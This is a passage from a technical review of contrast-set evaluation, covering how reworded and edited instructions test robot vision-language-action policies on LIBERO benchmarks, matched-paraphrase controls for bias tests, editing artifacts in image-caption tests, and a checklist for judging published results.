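A policy that ignores its instruction would pass tests that only reword the instruction. Wu and colleagues therefore call edits to wording and appearance potentially "spuriously forgiving." An evaluator who ran only rewording tests would conclude that VLA-Adapter and π0.5 understand language well.

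In tests by Fang and colleagues, OpenVLA-OFT completed 98.4% of tasks in LIBERO-Object scenes with an instruction and 98.2% without one. In tests by Wu and colleagues, also in LIBERO-Object scenes, it completed 89.0% when the instruction was reworded and none when the instruction was changed to ask for a different task. The policy could have reached 89.0% without using the instruction, so that score does not show that it understands paraphrases.

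A small drop in performance after language edits could mean that a model ignores language or that it understands every paraphrase. In LIBERO-Plus, language edits caused the second-smallest drop of seven kinds of edit. Hou and Zhao take this as a sign that the models ignore language, but this result alone doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Policies that rewording does break

Some policies do fail when the wording changes. Zhou and colleagues disagree with themselves on this point, since their introduction describes severe sensitivity to paraphrases while their results section describes apparent stability. LIBERO-Para tests it on a larger scale, with 4,092 trials that reword the instructions of LIBERO-Goal and leave the scene, starting state and success test unchanged. Yin and Zhang (2026), in *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action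 Models*, report these success rates:

| Policy | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| π0.5 | 97.6% | 71.4% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.9% | 64.7% |
| X-VLA | 97.8% | 62.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.3% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% |

These results are compatible with the vision shortcuts. All ten LIBERO-Goal tasks share one scene, so a policy has to use the instruction to tell them apart. Yin and Zhang confirmed this for a modified π0.5, whose success rate fell from 75.6% to 2.9% when they gave its main language input the instruction for a different task.

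LIBERO-Goal only requires a policy to tell ten fixed sentences apart. The policy can learn them as ten labels without learning which other sentences mean the same thing, so an unfamiliar paraphrase may lead to the wrong movement or a poor one. In most other LIBERO scenes, the image is enough to select the movement, so rewording the instruction has much less effect. The same policy can therefore seem robust to rewording in one suite but not in another.

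Scores also depend on which paraphrases are used. On LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 scored 95% with LIBERO-PRO's rewordings but 71% with LIBERO-Para's, and VLA-Adapter scored 75% and 46%, respectively. LIBERO-Para's paraphrases presumably differ more from the original sentences.

Shared scenes don't explain every failure. On LIBERO's long tasks, OpenVLA-OFT completed 85.0% with no instruction in tests by Fang and colleagues, but only 38.5% with a reworded instruction in tests by Wu and colleagues. The two teams may have used different versions of the model. Unfamiliar words may also disrupt this policy more than a blank instruction does, which would mean that it responds to the text without following its meaning.

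Wulff and Cangelosi (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, found further signs that sensitivity depends on the kind of change. They altered the instructions for 10,000 recorded steps from LIBERO's long tasks and examined the next movements predicted by π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, another VLA. Both models' predictions changed little when the instruction used more abstract wording or named an object that wasn't in the scene. The predictions changed a lot when the instruction was empty, and even more when directions were reversed, such as "right" for "left". The study compared every prediction with the original demonstration, so it shows that the words affected the predicted movement, but it doesn't show whether the robot would have moved in the correct direction.

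Yin and Zhang also studied where paraphrase failures arise inside a policy. For each reworded instruction, they checked which of the ten original instructions produced the most similar movement. The match was correct 94% of the time for π0.5, 68% for VLA-Adapter and 52% for SmolVLA, compared with 10% by chance. In a second experiment, they replaced part of VLA-Adapter's internal activity under a paraphrase with its activity under the original wording, which raised its success rate from 60% to 96%.

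They conclude that the policies retain the meaning of a paraphrase but fail to turn it into the right movement. The matching test supports this for π0.5 and partly for the others. The replacement experiment is weaker evidence because the inserted activity came from the familiar instruction. That activity would have corrected the movement even if the paraphrase's own activity had contained nothing about the task.

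Before testing a policy on reworded instructions, an evaluator can run each scene with an empty instruction to see where the test will be informative. If the policy still completes the task without an instruction, a good score on paraphrases in that scene is not evidence that it understands them.

### Which remedies help with which edits

Fang and colleagues try to strengthen the effect of the instruction while the robot is running. At each step, they calculate one action with the instruction and one from the image alone, then combine them:

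a = a_image + ω(a_instruction − a_image).

With ω = 1, the robot performs its ordinary action. A larger ω exaggerates the instruction's effect on the action. Fang and colleagues use 1.5 for π0.5 and 3 for OpenVLA-OFT. The image-only action can come from the same policy with a blank instruction or from a second policy trained without instructions.

With the second policy, this action guidance raised π0.5's success rate on LIBERO-CF from 13.2% to 21.7% and reduced the share of trials in which π0.5 did the old task from 60.9% to 36.2%. Preventing the old task therefore often didn't lead to success on the new one. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate rose only from 0.4% to 2.1%, probably because its instruction had so little effect for the guidance to amplify.

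Training on new data has worked well for a single task but has been hard to extend to many. Hou and Zhao raised π0.5's success rate on one new task from about 4% to 90% with 56 demonstrations. When they trained it on five new tasks and one original task, its average on the new tasks rose from 0% to 28%. When they included all 40 original tasks, it averaged 4% on the same five. Two larger mixtures barely changed its score on all 59 new tasks, which went from 21.4% to 22.8% with one and 20.4% with the other. Hou and Zhao used one consumer graphics card and a method that trains only a small number of added parameters, so these results may underestimate the benefit of such data in full-scale training.

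Training data can also raise a policy's success under one kind of edit and barely change it under another. Zheng and colleagues pushed the simulated arm off course during training demonstrations and recorded its recovery. They also labelled short stretches of movement with the target's location relative to the gripper. Training π0.5 on this data raised its success rate from 20.5% to 39.5% under position edits, but only from 28.0% to 30.5% under task edits, which require the policy to choose a different object.

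Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *APT*, report the opposite pattern for LangForce, a training method that makes a policy's actions depend more strongly on the instruction. LangForce averaged 21% under LIBERO-PRO's task edits, compared with about 1% for π0.5, but under position edits it averaged 7% and π0.5 averaged 21%. They suggest that the stronger emphasis on language suppresses visual information that the policy needs to find moved objects.

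Their own method first uses images and actions to train the part of the network that produces movements, then adds instructions. It averaged 27% under position edits and 28% under task edits. Wu and colleagues also improved performance under both kinds of edit, using an intermediate representation from which a second copy of the model must be able to predict actions. Their policy scored 39.3% under position edits, compared with 26.8% for π0.5, and 37.1% under task edits, compared with 24.8%. The two policies scored about the same on reworded instructions.

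Yin and Zhang try to make policies robust to reworded instructions. They process the instruction with a separate language encoder, frozen during training, so that the camera image can't distort its representation of the words. On LIBERO-Para, this raised SmolVLA's score from 4.5% to 49.1% and VLA-Adapter's from 46.8% to 70.9%, without any paraphrases in the training data. π0.5, which already scored fairly well, gained only two points. These tests don't measure whether the method also helps when the instruction gives a new task but the image suggests the old one.

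### Planning agents and current scores

The largest gains come from systems in which a general-purpose model selects the target and a VLA does the delicate handling. Zheng and colleagues first tested whether dividing the task this way made sense. They used a conventional controller with exact object positions to bring the gripper above the correct object, then let π0.5 take over. π0.5 could evidently pick up most of the objects once the gripper was in the right place. It lifted the object in 93.1% of trials under position edits, compared with 42.3% without help, and in 91.5% under task edits, compared with 40.0%.

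The full system uses GPT-6 Astra to locate the objects in two camera views. A controller moves the arm through open space, and a retrained π0.5 grasps the object and puts it down. An extended version adds programs for some operations that π0.5 can't perform, such as pushing a plate steadily across the table. When GPT-6 Astra controlled the arm alone, it completed only 3.5% of a sample of tasks in the usual time and 8.9% when given three times as long.

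Zhang and colleagues take a similar approach in Harness VLA, using a coding agent as the planner. The agent can issue commands such as moving the arm, opening the gripper or running the VLA for a short time, and can retry after a failed grasp. The table shows both systems' results on LIBERO-PRO.

| System | Reworded | Appearance | Position | Task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone (Zheng and colleagues) | 92.0% | 80.2% | 22.2% | 25.2% |
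| With GPT-6 Astra and retraining | 95.4% | 83.8% | 47.5% | 52.6% |
| With added programs as well | 96.8% | 88.1% | 80.5% | 72.1% |
| π0.5 alone (Zhang and colleagues) | – | – | 48.3% | 51.8% |
| Harness VLA with Codex | – | – | 68.8% | 75.5% |
| Harness VLA with Claude Code | – | – | 79.8% | 85.0% |

On position and task edits, the two hardest of the four kinds, Harness VLA with Claude Code averages 82.4% and the extended system of Zheng and colleagues averages 76.3%. Over all four kinds, the extended system averages 84.4%. The best systems thus no longer typically collapse under position and task edits, though VLAs that work alone often still do.

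The two baselines for π0.5 differ widely because the studies used different trained versions. Zhang and colleagues used one whose name suggests training on all 130 LIBERO tasks, whereas the four standard suites contain only 40, so its training may have included some of the edited tasks. Published scores for π0.5 under task edits range from about 1% to 52%, so an evaluator should compare a remedy with the same version of the policy without the remedy, tested in the same study.

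Both systems also benefit from knowledge of the benchmark. Asking GPT-6 Astra for help in every trial raised the original π0.5's success under task edits from 28.0% to 58.0%, but lowered it under rewordings from 92.5% to 66.0%. Zheng and colleagues therefore tried both modes on a few trials from each of LIBERO-PRO's 16 suites and used the better mode for that suite. Since every suite contains only one kind of edit, this choice effectively relies on knowing in advance which kind to expect, which a robot in someone's kitchen would have to work out for itself.

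Harness VLA practises on one example of each task and stores the successful sequence of commands. Without this memory, its success rate on LIBERO-Goal was 87% with no edits, 79% under task edits and 31% under position edits. The VLA alone scored 42% under the same position edits. Planning without practice helped the robot choose a new target, but in this suite it made the robot worse at handling a new layout.

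### Evidence from real robots

Nearly all of these results come from simulation, mostly from the same few LIBERO scenes. Fang and colleagues also tested π0.5 on a real Franka arm. In most scenes, they trained it with 20 demonstrations of one task and a single demonstration of each of two alternatives, then ran 10 trials per instruction.

In one scene with three identical cups, the main training task was to pick up the middle one. The arm still reached for the middle cup in 8 of 10 trials when the instruction was to pick up the left cup, and in 7 of 10 when it was to pick up the right cup. The arm made far fewer errors with drink cans. After training mainly on Coke, it reached for the correct can in all 10 trials with Sprite and 9 of 10 with Fanta. In a longer task, the robot had learned to put an apple and then a banana on a tray, and it often added the banana when the instruction was to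 put only the apple there.

Fang and colleagues deliberately imbalanced the training data, so these trials show that vision shortcuts can occur on a real robot but not how common they are. A second demonstration of each alternative raised success from 2 to 8 out of 10 for putting a cup on a plate, and by the same amount for putting it in a basket. Success rose from 1 to 4 for the left cup but fell from 3 to 2 for the right cup. Action guidance raised success by an average of 17.2 percentage points across the real scenes, but increased the time to compute each sequence of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds.

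Zheng and colleagues tested their planning system on laboratory glassware, with 20 trials per task in each condition. They added distracting objects or moved the targets to places not shown in the demonstrations. Success rose from 15.3% with π0.5 alone to 54.4% with GPT-6 Astra's guidance on single-step tasks, and from 0.8% to 31.7% on multi-stage tasks. These trials changed the scene but not the requested task, so they don't test whether the planner's large gains under task edits in simulation also occur on a real robot.

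## When a contrast-set result misleads

A model can fail the edited copy of a pivot it passed because the test is faulty, even if it has the ability the edit tests. LIBERO-PRO's released code read each instruction from a file name, which kept the original wording. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* explains that when the task changed, policies still received the old instruction while the scoring program checked for the new result, so even a robot that followed its instruction perfectly would have failed.

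LIBERO-PRO's maintainers have acknowledged the error. With the right instructions, π0.5 succeeded in 53% of trials with a changed task in LIBERO-Spatial, 21% in LIBERO-Goal, 17% on the long tasks and 11% in LIBERO-Object, up from 1% or 2% in the first published results. The error probably explains most of this difference, because π0.5's old and new scores are similar on position edits, which keep the original instruction and so weren't affected. The error also made the rewording test meaningless, because the policy never saw the new wording.

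The corrected scores are still low, which could mean that the edited tasks are impossible. To check this, the researchers wrote a simple program that read the target from the new instruction and moved the arm using the objects' exact positions. It completed 90 of 100 trials on the LIBERO-Object task edits, where π0.5 completed 11%.

### Cases that are harder or ambiguous

For language and images, people can serve the same purpose as that program, as they did for four of the 2020 datasets. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used this control for a test in which a model sees a photograph and chooses between its caption and an edited caption that no longer fits. People scored between 97% and 100% on every kind of edit, so the captions were not too ambiguous to answer. When the edit swapped two objects or two attributes, none of 17 versions of CLIP, a widely used model that matches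 pictures with text, scored above 75%.

Comparing a model's scores with people's scores can miss difficulties that affect only models. Each test item in Winoground has two photographs and two captions that contain the same words in a different order. *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that a model can fail an item because it can't locate a small or out-of-focus object, even if it understands word order. People recognize blurry objects much better, so their high scores wouldn't reveal this problem. An evaluator can check for it by first asking the model whether the object is in the picture.

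### Choosing an object and finishing the task

A robot can interpret an edit correctly and still drop the object. *From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced INT-ACT, a set of 50 simulated tasks that records whether the gripper approached the right object, grasped it and finished the task. The table shows the results for a fine-tuned version of π0.

| Tasks | Approached the right object | Grasped it | Finished |
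|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.0% | 77.8% | 47.6% |
| Unfamiliar object as the destination | 100% | 66.1% | 24.4% |
| Instruction also rules out an irrelevant object | 71.9% | 44.4% | 22.2% |
| Common-sense description, with distracting objects | 38.9% | 17.2% | 10.6% |

When the destination was unfamiliar, π0 finished about half as many tasks but always approached the right object. It also grasped the object less often, even though the object was the same, so the edit evidently disrupted its movement. The approach rate can't show whether π0 understood the new destination, because it only measures whether π0 went to the right object. An evaluator should measure the choice that the edit changed, which here is where π0 puts the object.

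A high approach rate is also easy to achieve when the table holds few other objects. The original scenes contain only the object to move and its destination. When INT-ACT combined distracting objects with a harder description, π0 approached the right object in only 38.9% of trials, so many of its failures in that test did come from its choice of object.

Other studies disagree about how many failures come from execution, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction. Xu and colleagues ran π0.5 on 20 chained tasks and attributed all 20 failures to language. The model did the wrong step or switched at the wrong time in 12 trials and mistook the target in 8. But *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026), which used a low-cost real arm, found that π0.5 made the fewest semantic errors of the tested policies and still made many execution errors. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing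 Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) tested a system that highlights the right object in the robot's camera images. Difficulty handling that object still caused 41% to 87% of failures, depending on the benchmark.

Watching what a robot does instead of the requested task can also correct a mistaken explanation. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* swapped two objects in LIBERO-Object scenes and found that π0.5 usually picked up whatever stood in the target's old place. When the paper also shifted the object in that place by 10 centimetres, the arm followed it in all nine trials. π0.5 was therefore choosing the wrong object but using its cameras to guide the grasp, not repeating a memorised movement to fixed coordinates, as the swap alone would suggest.

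When several parts of the instruction were changed at once in LIBERO-Goal, π0.5 responded in 21 of 30 trials by doing a different task it had learned in training. A policy that ignored language would have kept doing the original task, so the instruction did affect which task π0.5 chose, even though it chose the wrong one.

### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

A model can also give a different answer because it is sensitive to any change in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this with 919 medical exam questions in which the patient's gender should not affect the diagnosis. An 8-billion-parameter model based on DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of cases when they changed the gender, and in 14.1% when they only paraphrased a sentence. The first figure alone could be mistaken for evidence of gender bias, but chance could easily produce the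 difference between the two. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small difference that is less likely to be due to chance.

The paraphrase has to change about as much text as the edit. When Yang and colleagues paraphrased 5% of the tokens in a set of patient descriptions, Llama-3.1-8B changed 6% of its answers about whether the patient could manage at home. When they paraphrased 60%, it changed 14%. They therefore measure the share of tokens that each edit changes and ask GPT-5.2 for a paraphrase that changes the same share, within half a percentage point. If none of 50 attempts succeeds, they use the closest one that doesn't exceed the target.

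For each prompt p, they then compare the effect of the edit p′ with the effect of the paraphrase p″:

Δ = d(p, p′) − d(p, p″),

where d measures how much the model's answer changes. If Δ is positive on average, and by more than chance would explain, the edit has an effect beyond that of rewording.

The simplest choice for d is whether the answer flips, but this discards information. Suppose that an edit lowers the probability of "yes" from 95% to 85%. The answer is still "yes", so the flip rate doesn't change. A measure that compares the probabilities directly will register the shift. One such measure is the Jensen-Shannon divergence,

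JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M),

where P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, M is their average, and KL(P‖M) = Σ P log₂(P/M). It runs from 0 to 1 and is about 0.02 in this example. In simulations, JSD detected moderate effects that flip rates almost always missed. It requires the probability of each answer, though, which isn't available for closed models such as Claude.

Yang and colleagues used matched paraphrases to recheck four tests of bias or sensitivity:

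| Test | Effect without the comparison | Result with matched paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| MedPerturb: gender and writing style in medical descriptions | The original study reported sensitivity to both | 5 of 120 statistical tests significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model |
| Q-Pain: race and gender in decisions about pain treatment | 5 of 28 comparisons between groups significant for GPT-2 Large | Paraphrases also had significant effects in 4 of those 5 |
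| DiscrimEval: age, race and gender in decisions about people | Average shifts of up to 1.0 in log-odds | None of 14 comparisons significant |
| Bias in Bios: guessing whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse | Expected bias from well-known stereotypes | Bias confirmed: changing a biography to female lowers the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5 |

Two checks show that the method detects large effects and is not prone to false alarms. Yang and colleagues changed the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male, and the two Llama models changed 87% and 96% of their answers. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answers to that question.

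Repeating the original prompt is not an adequate substitute for paraphrasing it. In MedPerturb, 14 of 24 combinations of edit, question and model changed the answers more than repeating the prompt did. Only 2 of those 14 also had a significant effect compared with paraphrases, though the two comparisons used different statistics.

The DiscrimEval result is less convincing than the MedPerturb one because the tests compare the size of the changes and ignore their direction. Suppose that changing an applicant's race lowers the log-odds of approval by 1 in every case, while a paraphrase raises them by 1 in half the cases and lowers them by 1 in the rest. A test of size finds no difference, even though only the change of race consistently harms one group. The shift of 1.0 in DiscrimEval is a signed average, so changes in opposite directions would have largely cancelled out. The tests may therefore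 have missed a bias.

For Bias in Bios, Yang and colleagues used a regression to test the direction of the changes in answers. For the larger model, changing the gender flipped only 0.7 percentage points more answers than paraphrasing did, but the regression showed a clear shift against women.

A matched paraphrase that accidentally changes the meaning makes the comparison too strict and can hide a real effect. Large edits are also hard to match. In MedPerturb, GPT-5.2 matched 98% of the gender edits, but only 22% of edits that changed more than a fifth of the tokens.

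These studies concern edits that shouldn't change the answer, but the same control works for behaviour-changing edits. An evaluator can pair each pivot with one such edit and a paraphrase of equal size, then count the errors on both. A model that ignores edits will fail most of the edited cases and pass most of the paraphrases, while a model sensitive to any rewording will fail both at similar rates.

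People should check that the paraphrases preserve the meaning, because automatic similarity scores can be misleading. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) found that in models' internal representations, a sentence is often closer to one with similar words but a different meaning than to a true paraphrase.

### Traces left by editing

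Editing can leave clues to the right answer that let a model pass without the ability being tested. Before SugarCrepe, several image-text tests used programs to make wrong captions by replacing, swapping or shuffling words. This produced captions such as "The grass is eating the horse", which a model can reject without seeing the picture. Hsieh and colleagues tried two text-only models, one that estimates whether a sentence is plausible and one that checks its grammar. These models beat all 17 versions of CLIP on 9 of 10 existing tasks.

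SugarCrepe used ChatGPT to write more natural wrong captions, and people removed any that still described the picture. A program then compared the plausibility and grammar scores of the right and wrong captions in each pair. It discarded pairs until each combination of score differences was as common as its opposite, so neither score favoured the right caption. The two models that saw only the captions then scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

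But the balancing only works against those two models. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned another text-only model on captions from COCO, the photo collection that supplied SugarCrepe's right captions. The model learned what those captions usually look like and averaged 82.4% on SugarCrepe, while CLIP, which also saw the pictures, averaged 72.9%. Even without such training, Llama 2 could pick the right caption more than 90% of the time when the edit added an object or attribute. It did so by choosing the caption with the higher total probability, which favours the shorter, unedited caption.

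One blind model's failure is therefore weak evidence that a test has no traces. In *Whispers from the Neighbors* (2026), GPT-2 solved 97% to 98% of an older word-order test without images but only 44.4% of SugarCrepe. An evaluator who tried only GPT-2 would have wrongly concluded that SugarCrepe requires the images.

Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, and scoring several pictures and captions together, as Winoground does. Each Winoground caption is right for one picture and wrong for the other, so a model that can't see the pictures never chooses the right caption for both. An evaluator can test a robot the same way by giving it one instruction in two scenes that require different movements, and two instructions in one scene.

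### When edits remove a misleading cue

Edited cases can also retain the word patterns of the original dataset. In *Competency Problems*, Gardner and colleagues analyse tasks in which no single word should reveal the answer. "Amazing" is more common in positive film reviews, but it can also appear in negative ones, so a competent reader looks at the context. In their ideal dataset with two labels, the examples containing any given word would therefore be split evenly between the labels.

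They test for departures from this ideal with

z = (p̂ − ½) / √(1 / 4n),

where n is the number of examples that contain the word and p̂ is the share of them with the positive label. A share of 52% gives z = 0.4 in 100 examples, which is easily chance, but z = 4 in 10,000 examples, which is not. Larger datasets therefore reveal many slight imbalances in common words, and models can learn these too.

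Whether editing removes an imbalance depends on three probabilities. The probability that the original writer threw away a negative example containing the word is r. As a result, 1 / (2 − r) of the remaining examples with the word are positive. Among edited texts that contain the word, e is the probability that the editor added it, and s is the probability that the edit reversed the label.

If the word was already there, the original label was positive with probability 1 / (2 − r). If the editor added it, that probability was ½. Overall, the original label was positive with probability

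P = (1 − e) / (2 − r) + e / 2.

The edited label is positive if the original was positive and the edit preserved it, or if the original was negative and the edit reversed it:

Q = (1 − s)P + s(1 − P).

Subtracting ½ and simplifying gives the imbalance that remains:

Q − ½ = r(1 − e)(1 − 2s) / (2(2 − r)).

This is zero only if r = 0, e = 1 or s = ½. If r = 0, the original data had no bias. If e = 1, every word in an edited text is new, so the edit is not small. That leaves s = ½, so in practice editors should aim to reverse the label about half the time.

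The usual practice of reversing the label in every edit can leave a cue in the edited examples. Suppose two thirds of the original examples with "amazing" are positive. If every edit keeps the word and reverses the label, only one third of the edited examples are positive. The word now predicts a negative label, and a model could exploit that on the edited cases. If each original example has one edit, the two imbalances cancel out when the evaluator counts both cases, which is another reason to score complete pairs.

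The formula assumes that the choice of words to edit has nothing to do with whether the label changes. Gardner and colleagues treat the result as a guideline because, as they acknowledge, human editors can't meet this condition. In the BoolQ contrast sets, the median word had s = 0.43, and nearly all the detectable imbalances disappeared. In the IMDb sets, every edit reversed the label, but the imbalances stayed much the same instead of reversing. This is probably because editors replaced words such as "awful" with words such as "wonderful", so positive words still went with positive labels. BERT's fairly good score on those edits is therefore weak evidence that it understood whole reviews.

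Balancing words can't identify every shortcut. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, shows that a word can correlate with a label even if changing the word would not affect the right answer, and that a word can matter to the answer without correlating with the label. For example, a director's name might be common in positive reviews because the films are good. The word "not" might appear equally often in positive and negative reviews but reverse the meaning of a sentence. *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) adds that too much balancing removes meaningful information along with the misleading cues. Someone who knows the task has to decide which cues a competent model should ignore.

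### What a pass shows

Passing a contrast set shows only that the model handled the edits someone tried. Gardner and colleagues accordingly describe contrast sets as having only negative predictive power. Adding a case to a set can turn a pass into a failure but never a failure into a pass, so the measured consistency is an upper limit on how often the model would get every case near a pivot right.

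A contrast set can't prove that a model will always be right. Ordinary test sets, challenge sets and adversarial tests have the same limitation, because they are all finite. But a random test set, unlike a hand-picked set of edits, lets us estimate a model's average performance on similar data.

A pass can still rule out a particular shortcut. If a robot reliably puts the bowl on the plate or the stove as instructed, starting from the same scene, it can't be choosing the destination from the image alone, though it may only have memorised the two instructions.

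A contrast-set score also says little about how often a model will fail in use, because editors don't choose edits according to how often users make such requests. If a model's failure rate on edits of kind k is fₖ, and such cases make up a share wₖ of real use, its overall failure rate is

Σ wₖ fₖ.

Suppose a robot fails on 60% of requests with a reversed direction and 5% of ordinary requests. A test with equal numbers of each gives a failure rate of 32.5%. If only 2% of real requests involve a reversed direction, the robot will fail about 6% of the time in use. An evaluator who has tagged the edits by kind and has usage records can correct the test's failure rate in this way, as long as the edits within each kind are typical of real requests.

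Random test sets need the same correction if their source differs from real use. SNLI's mix of crowd-written sentence pairs, for example, doesn't match the mix in any real application. Gardner and colleagues give up natural frequencies to test language understanding. But a company that only needs to sort ordinary film reviews may reasonably let its model use the word "amazing" as a clue.

Developers can also train on a published contrast set or on edits of the same kind. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP to reject edited captions, then tested it on captions made by the old rule-based methods and on SugarCrepe:

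| Fine-tuning | Replaced words, old method | Replaced words, SugarCrepe | Swapped words, old method | Swapped words, SugarCrepe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary captions only | 77.1% | 84.8% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| With replacement edits | 94.5% | 88.3% | 90.0% | 74.9% |
| With swap edits | 82.9% | 85.5% | 94.5% | 76.2% |
| People, for comparison | 95.3% | 98.7% | 100% | 99.5% |

Training on replacement edits brought CLIP within a point of human performance on the old replacement test, but raised its SugarCrepe score by only 3.5 points. Most of the apparent progress probably came from learning to recognise unnatural captions. SugarCrepe has artifacts of its own, so even the 3.5-point gain may not be entirely due to better understanding.

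Training on edits can also teach a real but narrow ability. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* trained π0.5 on mirrored and shifted LIBERO scenes with unchanged instructions. The model's average success rose from 36% to 59% on tests that swapped objects' positions, but only from 21% to 28% on tests that changed the task. In LIBERO-Spatial scenes, the trained policy largely stopped carrying the bowl to its old destination when the instruction named a new one. But it still picked up the bowl when the instruction named a different object, probably because every instruction in its training data for that suite involved the bowl.

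Contrast sets and random test sets are equally vulnerable to leaked answers, and developers can overfit either. Keeping some edits private helps against both problems. Evaluators should also withhold whole kinds of edit from contrast sets, because a model can learn the editor's habits without seeing the test cases.

### Checklist for a published result

- **Input:** Did the model receive the edited version, and did the scoring program check for the new answer? For robots, look for a log of the instructions.
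- **Difficulty:** How did people score on the original and edited cases? For robots, check whether a scripted controller or a person operating the arm could complete the edited task.
- **Kinds of edit:** Are the scores for behaviour-changing and behaviour-preserving edits separate? A combined score can hide a model that ignores every edit.
- **Cause of failure:** Is there a separate score for the choice that the edit changed, such as the object or destination? Without one, a failed trial may be due to poor handling.
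- **Sensitivity to wording:** Is there a comparison with paraphrases of similar size, and did the evaluator repeat the runs?
- **Traces:** How well do several models do without the image, the premise or the instruction?
- **Selection:** Did the editors keep the cases that models passed? Filtering by model errors, or by a language model's judgement of validity, can bias the score.
- **Sample size:** How many pivots are there, and do the error bars treat all edits of a pivot as one group?
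- **Training:** Could the model have trained on these cases or on edits of the same kind? An improvement is more convincing if it extends to a kind of edit that the developers didn't use.
- **Claim:** Do the authors claim a specific weakness, a general ability or a failure rate in real use? A failure rate also requires evidence of how often each kind of case occurs.
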